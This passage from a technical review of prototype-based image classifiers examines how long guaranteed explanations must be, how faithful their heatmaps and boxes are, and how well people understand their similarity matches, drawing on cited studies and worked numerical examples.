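| Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

A ProtoPNet explanation typically shows about ten prototypes. For birds, guaranteeing the prediction took more than 20 times as many, even when the prediction was correct. An earlier workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, reported 306 prototypes for correct predictions and 673 for wrong ones on the same birds, but its network was only 68% accurate, compared with 84% here.

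Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original ProtoPNet explanations are misleading, which goes further than their results. Many correctly classified cars could need ten prototypes or fewer even though the average is 12.3. The worst case also covers every combination of similarities that the stated facts allow, including some that real photographs may never produce. For example, nobody has shown a photograph that produces the penguin's similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The averages are therefore better read as the number of facts this kind of proof needs than as the number that real images require.

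Counts of pairs and prototypes are not directly comparable, because a prototype's highest similarity also limits its similarity to every other patch. Soria and colleagues therefore multiply the top-k counts by the number of patches before comparing. For correctly classified birds, this turns 217 prototypes into about 10,600 pairs, which makes the triangle method look much more compact. The conversion may be a fair measure of information, but a user still has to read 217 statements with the top-k method and 671 with the triangle method. The figure of 6.2 pairs for MNIST also looks doubtful, because the later paper says the minimum number of pairs is the number of patches, and this network had 16.

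Wrong predictions needed more facts than correct ones on every dataset with results for both. For birds and pets, the triangle method needed the distances for every possible pair to guarantee the wrong prediction. The paper also claims this for flowers, but its table gives 973.5 out of 16,320 pairs. Soria and colleagues suggest using explanation length as a sign of uncertainty. This is plausible because a wrong prediction often has only a small lead over other classes, which takes more facts to guarantee. But the class scores already give the size of the lead, and the paper does not test whether explanation length adds any information.

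### Other measures of closeness

In August 2026, Soria and colleagues extended the method to networks that do not use ordinary Euclidean distance, in *Beyond L2*. For cosine similarity they apply the triangle inequality to the angle between vectors. If a patch has similarity a to one prototype, and that prototype has similarity b to another, the patch's similarity to the second prototype lies between

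ab − √(1 − a²)√(1 − b²) and ab + √(1 − a²)√(1 − b²).

In the first bird example, the new photograph had a similarity of 0.80 to Sparrow A, and the two sparrow prototypes had a similarity of 0.6 to each other. By the formula, the photograph's similarity to Sparrow B had to be between 0 and 0.96, and the actual value was 0.96.

PIP-Net, another prototype network, applies a softmax at each patch, as OPAL does, so a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype leaves at most 0.1 for all the others combined. Its final layer has no negative weights, and most of its weights are zero. Listing every prototype with a nonzero weight for the predicted class therefore gives that class's exact score. For prototypes that are Gaussian distributions with the same width in every direction, one can convert the similarities back into Euclidean distances.

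The next table gives the shortest average explanation for each network, counted in prototypes.

| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 |
| PIP-Net | 103 | 30 | 18 |
| TesNet (cosine) | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| Gaussian prototypes | 257 | 63 | 95 |

Soria and colleagues say PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on all three datasets, but on pets TesNet needed only 4.4% of its prototypes, which is about 16 if it has 370 like ProtoPNet. PIP-Net was 0.6 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate than ProtoPNet. TesNet was the most accurate network on pets and birds.

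They credit PIP-Net's sparse, non-negative final layer for its short explanations. This fits the results on flowers and pets, where the method based on that layer gave the shortest lists. On birds, the top-k method gave the list of 18, while the method based on the sparse layer needed 28% of the prototypes. The softmax may have helped more there, because once the listed similarities drop close to zero, the rest must be close to zero too.

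The paper recommends comparing networks by relative size, the share of all possible facts that an explanation uses. By this measure, the softmax-based method did best, at 0.1% to 0.2%. But on pets this still came to 190 pairs, and a user has to read all of them no matter how many were possible. The geometric methods can also be very slow. For ProtoPNet on birds, the sphere method took an average of about 41 minutes per image, and for TesNet and the Gaussian network both geometric methods ran out of time.

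### Long guarantees and short lists

These explanations can contain hundreds of similarity scores, which nobody will read. Soria and colleagues accept this objection in the workshop paper, writing that it would be "dishonest" to call such an explanation interpretable. They still give sufficiency priority over length, because a short list without a guarantee can mislead. They also argue that a long explanation can reflect the network itself, since there may be no short explanation with a guarantee if the prototypes of different classes are poorly separated.

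The second reply is convincing. The long lists for ProtoPNet are evidence that its decisions depend on many similarities at once, or at least that ten are rarely enough to determine the output. A designer can use this information to build a better network. The differences between architectures support this, since PIP-Net needed 18 prototypes for birds where ProtoPNet needed 314. The average of 18 has a standard deviation of 38, so many birds probably needed far fewer.

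The first reply is weaker as advice on what to show a user. A list too long for her to take in doesn't protect her from misunderstanding, and none of the three papers tested the explanations with readers. A short list misleads mainly when she takes it for a guarantee. One could instead show her the largest effects on the lead over the runner-up, along with the sum of the rest. For the penguin, this would be +80 for the royal beak, +30 for the crests, −30 for the emperor's neck patch and −12 for everything else, which add up to the lead of 68. This list is short and exact for this image, though it may not apply to other images. In a network with 2,000 prototypes, the remainder might be large, but she would at least know that the pictures she sees account for only a small part of the decision.

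Neither kind of list explains how the encoder turned the photograph into vectors, and the workshop paper acknowledges that its explanations assume the image was encoded properly.

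## Which part of the input produced the similarity

Finding the pixels that produced a similarity score is a separate problem from computing the score. The box drawn around a bird's head is supposed to mark those pixels, but the usual boxes can't be relied on to do so.

### From grid to box

ProtoPNet compares each prototype with a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, which gives a coarse map of 49 similarity scores. It enlarges this map to the size of the photograph by interpolating smoothly between the scores (upsampling), then draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the pixels above the 95th percentile. It does the same for the training photograph the prototype comes from.

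In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the top 5% is about 2,500 pixels, or the area of two and a half grid cells. The box therefore always covers at least 5% of the photograph, even if the network responded to a much smaller spot.

The procedure assumes that a cell in the top-left corner of the grid depends on the top-left corner of the photograph. However, each layer of a convolutional encoder computes its values from small neighbourhoods in the layer below, so the area of the image that can affect a value, called its receptive field, grows from layer to layer. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ResNet-50 encoder's receptive field measures 427 × 427 pixels, which is larger than the whole photograph. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) notes that ProtoPNet's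 code computes the size of the receptive field but never uses it.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, construct a tiny network whose map marks the wrong corner of the image. The input is 3 × 3 pixels, all 0 except for a 1 at the top left. The first layer copies every value one step down and to the right, so the 1 moves to the centre. The second layer does the same but keeps only every other position, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid with the 1 at the bottom right. Upsampling this grid would mark the bottom right of the image, although only the top-left pixel affects that value. This proves that the architecture doesn't guarantee that positions in the grid match positions in the image, but experiments are needed to measure how far they differ in trained networks.

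### Passing relevance back to the pixels

Instead of enlarging the grid, one can trace a score back through the encoder. Layer-wise relevance propagation does this one layer at a time. If node i contributed z_ij to node j, whose total input was z_j, and node j has relevance R_j, then node i receives

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) R_j.

For example, a node with relevance 2 that received 3 from one node and 1 from another passes 1.5 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. The calculation usually starts from a class score. In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) start instead from a prototype's similarity score and call their method Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP).

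Gautam and colleagues demonstrate PRP on photographs of horses, some of which carry a photographer's watermark. For one horse prototype, ProtoPNet's map covered the lower left corner of the image, which contained both grass and text. PRP assigned high relevance to the text. They found that most prototypes of an affected class had picked up features of the artefact, so deleting the prototypes that respond to it is not an easy fix. They therefore propose grouping the training images by their PRP maps and removing the affected images before training.

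### Deleting the marked pixels

Xu-Darme and colleagues tested which maps are faithful by deleting the pixels that each map ranked highest. They examined ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on the standard bird and car datasets, CUB200 and Cars196. ProtoTree uses similarities to prototypes to choose a path through a decision tree. It upsamples only the best-matching cell and sets the rest of the grid to zero.

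For each match, they blacked out up to 2% of the image in steps of 0.1% and measured the similarity score again at the same grid cell. The table gives the average share of the original score that remained for test images. A lower value means the pixels picked out by the map had more influence on the score. SmoothGrads, another method for tracing a score back to pixels, averages the score's gradient over noisy copies of the image.

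| Network and encoder | Images | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrads | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | Cropped birds | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | Cars | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Full bird photographs | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | Cars | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

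Upsampling did worse than both alternatives in every row, and for ProtoTree it was only slightly better than choosing pixels at random. The differences were small on cropped birds, probably because the bird fills most of the picture.

ProtoPNet's scores fell much further on the photographs from which the prototypes came. For birds with ResNet-50, 39% of the score remained with upsampling, 31% with PRP and 77% with random pixels. The logarithm in ProtoPNet's score may be part of the reason. A prototype matches its own source exactly, and raising the squared distance from 0 to just 0.01 halves the score.

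The logarithm also makes it harder to compare ProtoPNet with ProtoTree. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, deleting less than 2% of the image removed 80% of the score, while the same drop in ProtoTree took about 7%. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on a larger area. But the same change in the embedding lowers ProtoTree's score much less. At a squared distance of 0.1, ProtoTree's score, exp(−d²), is still 90% of its maximum, while ProtoPNet's is only 26% of its maximum.

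### A false appearance of bias

If a box falls on a branch instead of the bird, the network may have learned to recognize the background, or the map used to place the box may be wrong. Xu-Darme and colleagues checked how often the map is the cause. They took the 2% of pixels that each mapping method ranked highest and compared them with hand-drawn outlines of the birds. They counted a patch as irrelevant if fewer than 5% of these pixels lay on the bird.

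| Network and encoder | Upsampling: prototypes / test patches | PRP: prototypes / test patches |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 10.0% / 16.6% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1% / 8.8% | 1.4% / 8.0% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 0.5% / 0.5% |

Upsampling would make a user think that about half of ProtoTree's matches were of background, whereas with PRP almost none were. The longer version of the paper, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), points out that the 0.5% of prototypes was a single prototype.

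This does not show that ProtoTree ignores the background, because a patch with 90% of its pixels on a branch and 10% on the bird would count as relevant. In the paper's example, the better maps show that the network used the bird as well as the branches, but they don't show how much the background mattered.

Imprecise maps can also hide a real bias, as with the watermark. *ProtoMask* (2025) points out that when a ProtoPNet map spreads over the whole image, one can't tell whether the map is imprecise or the prototype really responds to all of it. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses PRP for its pictures, partly because of the results by Xu-Darme and colleagues.

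### Three conditions for a faithful map

Wolf and colleagues judge maps by general conditions that researchers had proposed for any method that assigns a number, called an attribution, to each input feature. They call a method faithful only if it meets all of them. ProtoPNet's maps break three:

- **Completeness** requires the attributions to add up to the difference in output between the input and a reference input. ProtoPNet's map shows values from all 49 cells, but the score comes only from the best one, so the pixel values don't add up to it.
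- **Dummy** requires an attribution of zero for a feature that has no effect on the output. In the 3 × 3 example, the bottom-right pixel gets a high value although it has no effect.
- **Sensitivity** requires a nonzero attribution for a feature whose change alters the output. Cutting the map at the 95th percentile sets the other 95% of pixels to zero, including any that influenced the score.

Wolf and colleagues also object to the logarithm because with it, the class scores are no longer weighted sums of the distances. The class scores are still weighted sums of the similarity scores, so this is a problem only if one wants to explain the distances themselves.

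Their own method, ProtoPFaith, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and meet all the conditions. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that pixel is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the pixels. Hidden pixels are set to a fixed baseline value. Suppose an image has two pixels, A and B, and the squared distance to a prototype is 1.0 with both hidden, 0.4 with only A visible, 0.9 with only B visible and 0.1 with both visible. Revealing A changes the distance by −0.6 if it comes first and by −0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.7. The value of B is the average of −0.1 and −0.3, or −0.2. The two values add up to −0.9, the total change in the distance.

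For n pixels the exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ combinations, which is too many to compute for a photograph. ProtoPFaith therefore approximates it by treating the visible pixels as a random selection of a given size and passing the resulting mean and variance through the network. To make this work, Wolf and colleagues drop ProtoPNet's logarithm and limit the encoder's outputs to values between 0 and 1. The guarantees apply to exact Shapley values, so ProtoPFaith meets the conditions only approximately. The guarantees are also relative to the baseline, and a different baseline can give different attributions.

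As a test, Wolf and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from each prototype's source image step by step and measured how far the embedding moved from the prototype. The score is negative, and a larger absolute value means the embedding moved farther.

| Images | ProtoPNet's maps | ProtoPFaith |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −0.0004 | −3.72 |
| Dogs | −0.0018 | −1.85 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.0014 | −8.82 |

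The differences exceed a factor of 1,000, far more than Xu-Darme and colleagues found between upsampling and PRP. One reason may be that this test measures raw distance, whereas their scores contain the logarithm, which magnifies very small distances. The test also favours ProtoPFaith, because a Shapley value is itself computed by hiding and revealing pixels. ProtoPFaith very probably finds more influential pixels, but the factor is a poor measure of how much better its pictures are.

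ProtoPFaith's maps are harder to read because they spread over most of the image and include large areas of background. In the X-rays, where the network had to detect pneumonia, the prototypes also responded to general anatomy such as the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues accept this as a consequence of faithfulness. If they are right, a prototype often doesn't correspond to any small patch of the image.

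### Changing the pixels outside the box

If the box marked on a photograph contained everything that affected the match with a prototype, changing the rest of the photograph would not change the match. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) defines spatial misalignment as the largest change in a prototype's similarity map that can be caused by altering only pixels outside the box.

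Their benchmark takes each test photograph of a bird and finds the prototype with the highest score. It draws the box with the 90th percentile as the threshold, then searches for a small alteration outside the box that lowers this score as much as possible. The search follows the gradient of the score, as in an adversarial attack. Four measures describe the effect:

- *Location change* is 1 minus the overlap of the old and new boxes, where the overlap is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. For two boxes of 50 × 50 pixels, one shifted sideways by 25, it is 1 − 1,250/3,750 ≈ 0.67.
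- *Activation change* is the share of the similarity score that disappears.
- *Rank change* counts how many more prototypes of other classes now score higher than the original one.
- *Accuracy change* is the difference in the network's accuracy on original and altered images.

In one example, the score falls by 75% even though every pixel in the box is unchanged. A user who took the box as the reason for the match would be wrong about that image.

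The benchmark measures a worst case, however. A carefully designed alteration can exploit connections that ordinary backgrounds rarely activate, so a large activation change shows that the surroundings can control the score, not that they usually do. A small change does not rule out such control, because the search may have missed a stronger alteration.

Sacha and colleagues also propose a training method to reduce misalignment. The network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the marked area hidden, and the loss includes the distance between the two similarity maps, ‖s − s̄‖. Half of the training images also have one to six rectangles replaced by grey or noise. They report that the method was effective on existing prototype networks. The method encourages the network to rely on the marked area but does not force it to, because the receptive field stays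 as large as before.

### Limiting what each patch can see

An encoder with a small receptive field prevents distant parts of the image from influencing a vector. Djoumessi and colleagues built Proto-BagNet, which combines prototypes with an existing encoder of this kind, BagNet, to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. Each vector depends on a patch of only 33 × 33 pixels in a 496 × 496 image.

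The method for drawing the box has to change along with the encoder. When Djoumessi and colleagues applied ProtoPNet's 95th-percentile rule to the new network, the box again surrounded almost the entire retina. The faithful box is the 33 × 33 patch that produced the best-matching vector.

To check whether the network used only the patches it showed, the researchers kept the five best patches for each of its ten prototypes and masked everything else. These fifty patches cover at most 22% of the scan. The AUC, a measure of how well the network ranks diseased scans above healthy ones, was about 0.992 with and without the mask. When the researchers also masked the patches that matched one disease prototype, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased scans fell by 0.42 on average.

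The test set contained 250 healthy scans and 248 with drusen.

| Network | Accuracy | Share of drusen scans detected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| BagNet without prototypes | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 94.0% |

Proto-BagNet missed about 15 diseased scans where ProtoPNet missed one, though Djoumessi and colleagues call the performance comparable. The small receptive field probably explains only part of this, since BagNet without prototypes scored only 0.6 points lower than ResNet-50. The researchers suspect that some of their other changes contributed, such as the penalties that keep prototypes distinct and similarity maps sparse. Drusen also suit the method because they fit into a small patch, while a bird's wing pattern may not.

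### Isolated parts in vision transformers

Vision transformers make the problem worse. They divide an image into patches, and in each layer a mechanism called self-attention lets every patch exchange information with every other one. After a few layers, the vector at the bird's head can contain information about its tail and the branch.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much existing networks rely on this leakage. They took each region that a network uses in its explanations and encoded it without the other patches, first with the trained weights and then after retraining the last layers under the same restriction. The table gives the accuracy on birds. IsoPartFormer is their own network, and its first figure is for a version with full attention.

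| Network | With leakage | Isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6% | – | 91.9% |

The middle column exaggerates the dependence, because the networks had never seen isolated regions in training and might fail for that reason alone. The last column is fairer because it gives accuracy after retraining. There, the three prototype networks depended heavily on leakage, but PDiscoFormer, which divides objects into parts, depended on it much less. On aircraft and cars, PDiscoFormer was more accurate after retraining than in its original form, although the paper reports an improvement only for another network, SOP.

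In a second test, Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part of the bird with the image's average colour and measured how much evidence the network still attributed to that part. The figure was between 66% and 84% for the four earlier networks in the table and 6% for IsoPartFormer.

IsoPartFormer first divides the bird into up to six parts, without using human annotations. Each part then passes through the transformer alone. Because some evidence lies in combinations of parts, the network also processes each of the 15 pairs together, but only in the last layers, and credits the result to the pair. If f_k is the embedding of part k, P_ck the prototype of that part for class c, and w_k the share of the object that the part covers, the part adds

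s · w_k · (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1)

to the score of class c, where s is a learned constant. Pairs add similar terms, and the class score is exactly the sum of all terms.

No term can be positive, so each one measures how much a mismatch lowers the class's score. Suppose s is 20 and the head covers 30% of the bird. If the head's cosine similarity is 0.9 to the sparrow's head prototype and 0.6 to the wren's, it lowers the sparrow's score by 0.6 and the wren's by 2.4. The head therefore contributes 1.8 to the sparrow's lead over the wren. The explanations show these differences, measured against the average of the three closest rival classes.

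Isolation lowered accuracy on birds, aircraft and cars by between 0.7 and 3.2 percentage points compared with the same network with full attention. But the contributions predicted the effect of removing a part from the image, with a rank correlation of 0.94. No earlier network exceeded 0.34.

The guarantee applies only after the network has divided the image into parts, and that step uses features of the whole photograph. The weight w_k also depends on the size of the entire bird. In principle, the outlines of the parts could carry information about the species, just as the selector in Jacovi and Goldberg's text classifier encoded its decision in the positions of words. This possibility is worth testing because Tomczyk and colleagues trained the dividing step partly on image classification.

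Attributions that add up exactly to the output can also be unfaithful. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) builds a network from B-cos layers, which multiply each output by a power of the cosine between the input and the layer's weights. For any given image, the network acts like a single matrix, so pixel contributions add up exactly to the activation of each visual concept, and concept contributions add up to the class score. But the matrix depends on the image. Suppose a B-cos unit has weights (1, 0), uses the cosine to the first power and receives the input (3, 4). The cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, all of it credited to the first number. If the second number were 0, the output would be 3. The second number therefore lowered the output by 1.2 but received a contribution of zero, which violates sensitivity even though the attributions satisfy completeness.

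### Attributing a similarity to pairs of features

All the methods so far explain one image at a time. But a similarity depends on two inputs, and a feature of one may matter only because of a feature in the other. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that explanations have to attribute similarity to pairs of features, such as "coffee" in one sentence and "coffee" in the other.

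Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, derive such attributions for models that embed two inputs a and b with the same encoder e and score them by the dot product e(a)·e(b). The method needs a neutral reference input r, for which they use a sequence of blank tokens. It moves from r to a in small steps and computes the encoder's Jacobian at each one, which is the table of how fast every coordinate of the embedding changes with every input feature. The average of these tables is the integrated Jacobian J_a. After doing the same for b, one gets the attribution for feature i of a and feature j of b as

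A_ij = (a − r)_i (J_aᵀ J_b)_ij (b − r)_j.

As the number of steps grows, the sum of all attributions approaches

e(a)·e(b) − e(a)·e(r) − e(r)·e(b) + e(r)·e(r).

It equals the similarity score exactly if the last three terms are zero, as they are when the encoder maps the reference to the zero vector.

A small example shows why this condition matters. Let the encoder map (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ + x₂, x₂), and let the reference be (0, 0). The inputs a = (1, 2) and b = (2, 1) have embeddings (3, 2) and (3, 1), so their score is 11. The four attributions are A₁₁ = 2, A₁₂ = 1, A₂₁ = 4 and A₂₂ = 4, which add up to 11. If the encoder adds 1 to its first coordinate, the embeddings become (4, 2) and (4, 1) and the score rises to 18. The attributions still add up to 11 because adding a constant does not change the Jacobian, so 7 points of the score are unexplained.

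Möller and colleagues meet the condition by subtracting the reference's embedding from every other embedding. They also have to give up cosine similarity, because one can't scale the zero vector to length 1. Both changes alter the scores, so the model needs further training. On a sentence-similarity benchmark, their best model's correlation with human ratings fell from 87.6 to 85.9, a drop they call modest. But both figures use cosine similarity. With the dot product, for which the exact sum holds, the adjusted model reached only 82.6. Opitz and colleagues also describe an approximate version that works on unmodified models.

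The average over a finite number of steps is an approximation, but its error is easy to check by comparing the sum of the attributions with the score. For vectors in the ninth layer of the best model, 50 steps gave an average error of 0.005. For the earliest layers, the error had not begun to settle after 2,500 steps. This seriously limits the explanations, because by the ninth layer each word's vector already contains information from the rest of the sentence. An attribution to the vector at "coffee" may therefore not concern the word "coffee", just as an attribution to a grid cell may not concern the pixels beneath it.

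Even exact attributions may not give a short explanation. The top 5% of token pairs added up to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. The standard deviation fell below 5 points only when at least 78% of the pairs were included.

The method needs two real inputs, so one could in principle adapt it to networks with projected prototypes. For squared Euclidean distance, ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b, it would cover only the last term, and the two lengths would need separate attributions. Two photographs of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so one would have to sum the attributions by region. The result might show that the new bird's wing matched the stored bird's wing, but it would not explain why, a limitation Möller and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

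## Whether people see the similarity that the model measures

Even if a method finds exactly the pixels behind a similarity score, the user still has to work out what makes the two patches similar to the network. Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether ProtoPNet meets their condition that the network scores two patches as similar if and only if they look alike to a person. A network can fail this condition by matching patches that look different to people or by separating patches that look the same, and the study has one experiment for each failure.

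An explanation can be faithful even when users misread it in this way. If the network matched two wings by their texture and used the match in its decision, the display is faithful, even if a user thinks the wings matched because of their colour. A plausible but unfaithful explanation makes sense to the user but misrepresents how the network made its decision. A more accurate heatmap can help with this second problem, but it doesn't show whether texture or colour mattered.

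### A head on the stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on bird photographs, each with a different encoder. They took photographs that the network classified correctly and prototypes that it matched sensibly, such as a head prototype matched to the bird's head. They then looked for a change to the pixels that would move the match elsewhere. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. In one published example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than the head had before the change, and still predicted the right species.

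To see how often this works, they tried to move the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs and counted a photograph as a success if at least one moved. They succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with the ResNet-18 encoder and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This measure is generous, because only one of the five prototypes has to move and the new place only has to score higher than the old one, even if both scores are low. Still, the network's similarity score for a head clearly depends on pixel patterns that people do not notice.

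Hoffmann and colleagues do not find this result very surprising, since tiny, carefully chosen changes can also make ordinary networks misclassify images. They consider their second experiment more relevant in practice, because it involves a kind of noise that occurs in real data.

### Compressed photographs

For the second experiment, they randomly chose 100 of the 200 bird species and saved all photographs of those species as heavily compressed JPEGs. Something similar could happen by accident if a hospital collected images of different diseases from different sources. They then trained three new ProtoPNets on the mixed data and compared the similarity scores for compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs.

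The compressed and uncompressed versions look almost identical to people, but in the published examples, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply without the compression. The scores did not all shrink by the same factor, so different prototypes scored highest.

| Encoder | Trained and tested without compression | Half the species compressed in training and testing | Half compressed in training, none in testing |
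|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Accuracy was higher with the compression than without it, probably because the network could use the traces of compression to narrow its choice to half of the species. When the traces were missing, accuracy fell to less than 50%. The drop must come from the species that were compressed in training, because the test photographs of the other species are the same in both cases. If the network classified about 80% of the photographs of those other species correctly, as it did overall, it classified only 9% to 18% of the photographs of the affected species correctly.

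A user could not learn this from the explanations. She would see a bird's head next to a similar head and assume that its shape or markings produced the match. The network did use the similarity between the two patches, but the pictures do not show which property of the patches mattered. Even a perfect box around the head would contain the traces of compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues urge caution but do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor may hope to learn something new from the network, than about birds, where people can easily spot an absurd match.

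### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested how closely the displayed prototypes must relate to the task. They took ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, and replaced its bird prototypes with parts of other photographs. The table gives the accuracy on birds for three encoders.

| Encoder | Original prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
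|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

With the best encoder, a network that explained every bird by its resemblance to cars lost only 1.5 percentage points.

The earlier bird example helps explain how this is possible. Sparrow B lies at (0.6, 0.8) and the new photograph at (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine similarity is 0.96. Suppose two car prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1) replace Sparrow B. Their similarities to the photograph are 0.80 and 0.60, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8 give a total of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.96. The same weights reproduce Sparrow B's similarity to every other photograph. ProtoViT's calculation is more complicated because it first searches for the best-matching patches, but it also ends with a weighted sum. The prototypes can therefore serve as reference points for locating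 an embedding, whatever their source photographs show.

These explanations are faithful in one respect, since the network does compute its output from similarities to car parts, but they are not plausible. In one example, a bird's eye matched a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4, and in others blue birds matched blue cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn that the reasons people are tempted to find for such matches are guesses, and that people make the same kind of guess when the prototypes show birds.

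They conclude that prototype networks are at most explainable and not interpretable. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because they altered the networks on purpose, and ordinary training takes prototypes from photographs of the right species. The experiment does show that high accuracy is no evidence that the displayed prototypes are meaningful. The prototypes from other bird species may be more worrying than the ones showing cars, because anyone would notice a car, but a user who is not an expert might accept a picture of the wrong bird.

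Their other experiment produced explanations that were plausible but unfaithful. They tampered with PIP-Net models that classify skin lesions and bone X-rays so that a small mark in a corner of the image would change the diagnosis. In the version meant to hide the mark's influence, the mark changed the diagnosis in 75% to 91% of the images, depending on the model and dataset. In the successful examples, the explanation highlighted ordinary-looking tissue and left out the mark, so even a doctor who read it perfectly would not have learned why the diagnosis changed.

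### Asking people to rate the matches

All these experiments relied on altered photographs or altered networks. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied how well people agree with ordinary prototype networks. They ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, testing ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on birds, along with two methods that explain decisions with heatmaps. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

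Participants rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two tasks, and neither was statistically significant.

The ProtoPNet result is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems. The reported p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what correlations over only ten values would give, probably one value for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation. The paper's wording also suggests that a negative correlation means agreement, presumably because rank 1 is the best match. If so, the correlation of −0.52 could reflect moderate agreement, but ten values are too few to confirm it.

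In another task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to see evidence as supporting what one already believes. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, so some participants may have trusted the computer regardless of the explanations.

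In the main task, participants saw explanations for four different species and had to pick the correct one, which made it harder to succeed by trusting the computer. When the network had classified the photograph correctly, participants picked the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree, and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, a heatmap method for ordinary networks. Guessing would give 25%. ProtoPNet's explanations therefore contained some useful information, but heatmaps without prototypes helped more.

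Kim and colleagues point out that their samples were small and that their participants were not bird experts. The researchers also had to simplify the explanations considerably. ProtoTree takes up to ten steps to reach a decision, but participants completed only the last two.

### Clear prototypes and unclear matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for relying on rating scales, which people use differently, and for showing ProtoPNet's imprecise boxes. They instead asked online workers to choose between explanations, and outlined the most active area of each heatmap. They compared six prototype networks and an unsupervised method on images of birds, cars, and cats and dogs.

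In 1,156 comparisons, workers saw two matches from different methods and chose the one whose marked regions were more alike. Workers chose TesNet's match in 71.9% of its comparisons and ProtoPNet's in 64.5%. But the better of two matches can still be poor, so in another 1,984 comparisons workers could also answer "both" or "none". The table gives the share of matches they accepted as similar in that round and the results of two further tests.

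| Network | Prototype itself acceptable | Match looks similar | Network's decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

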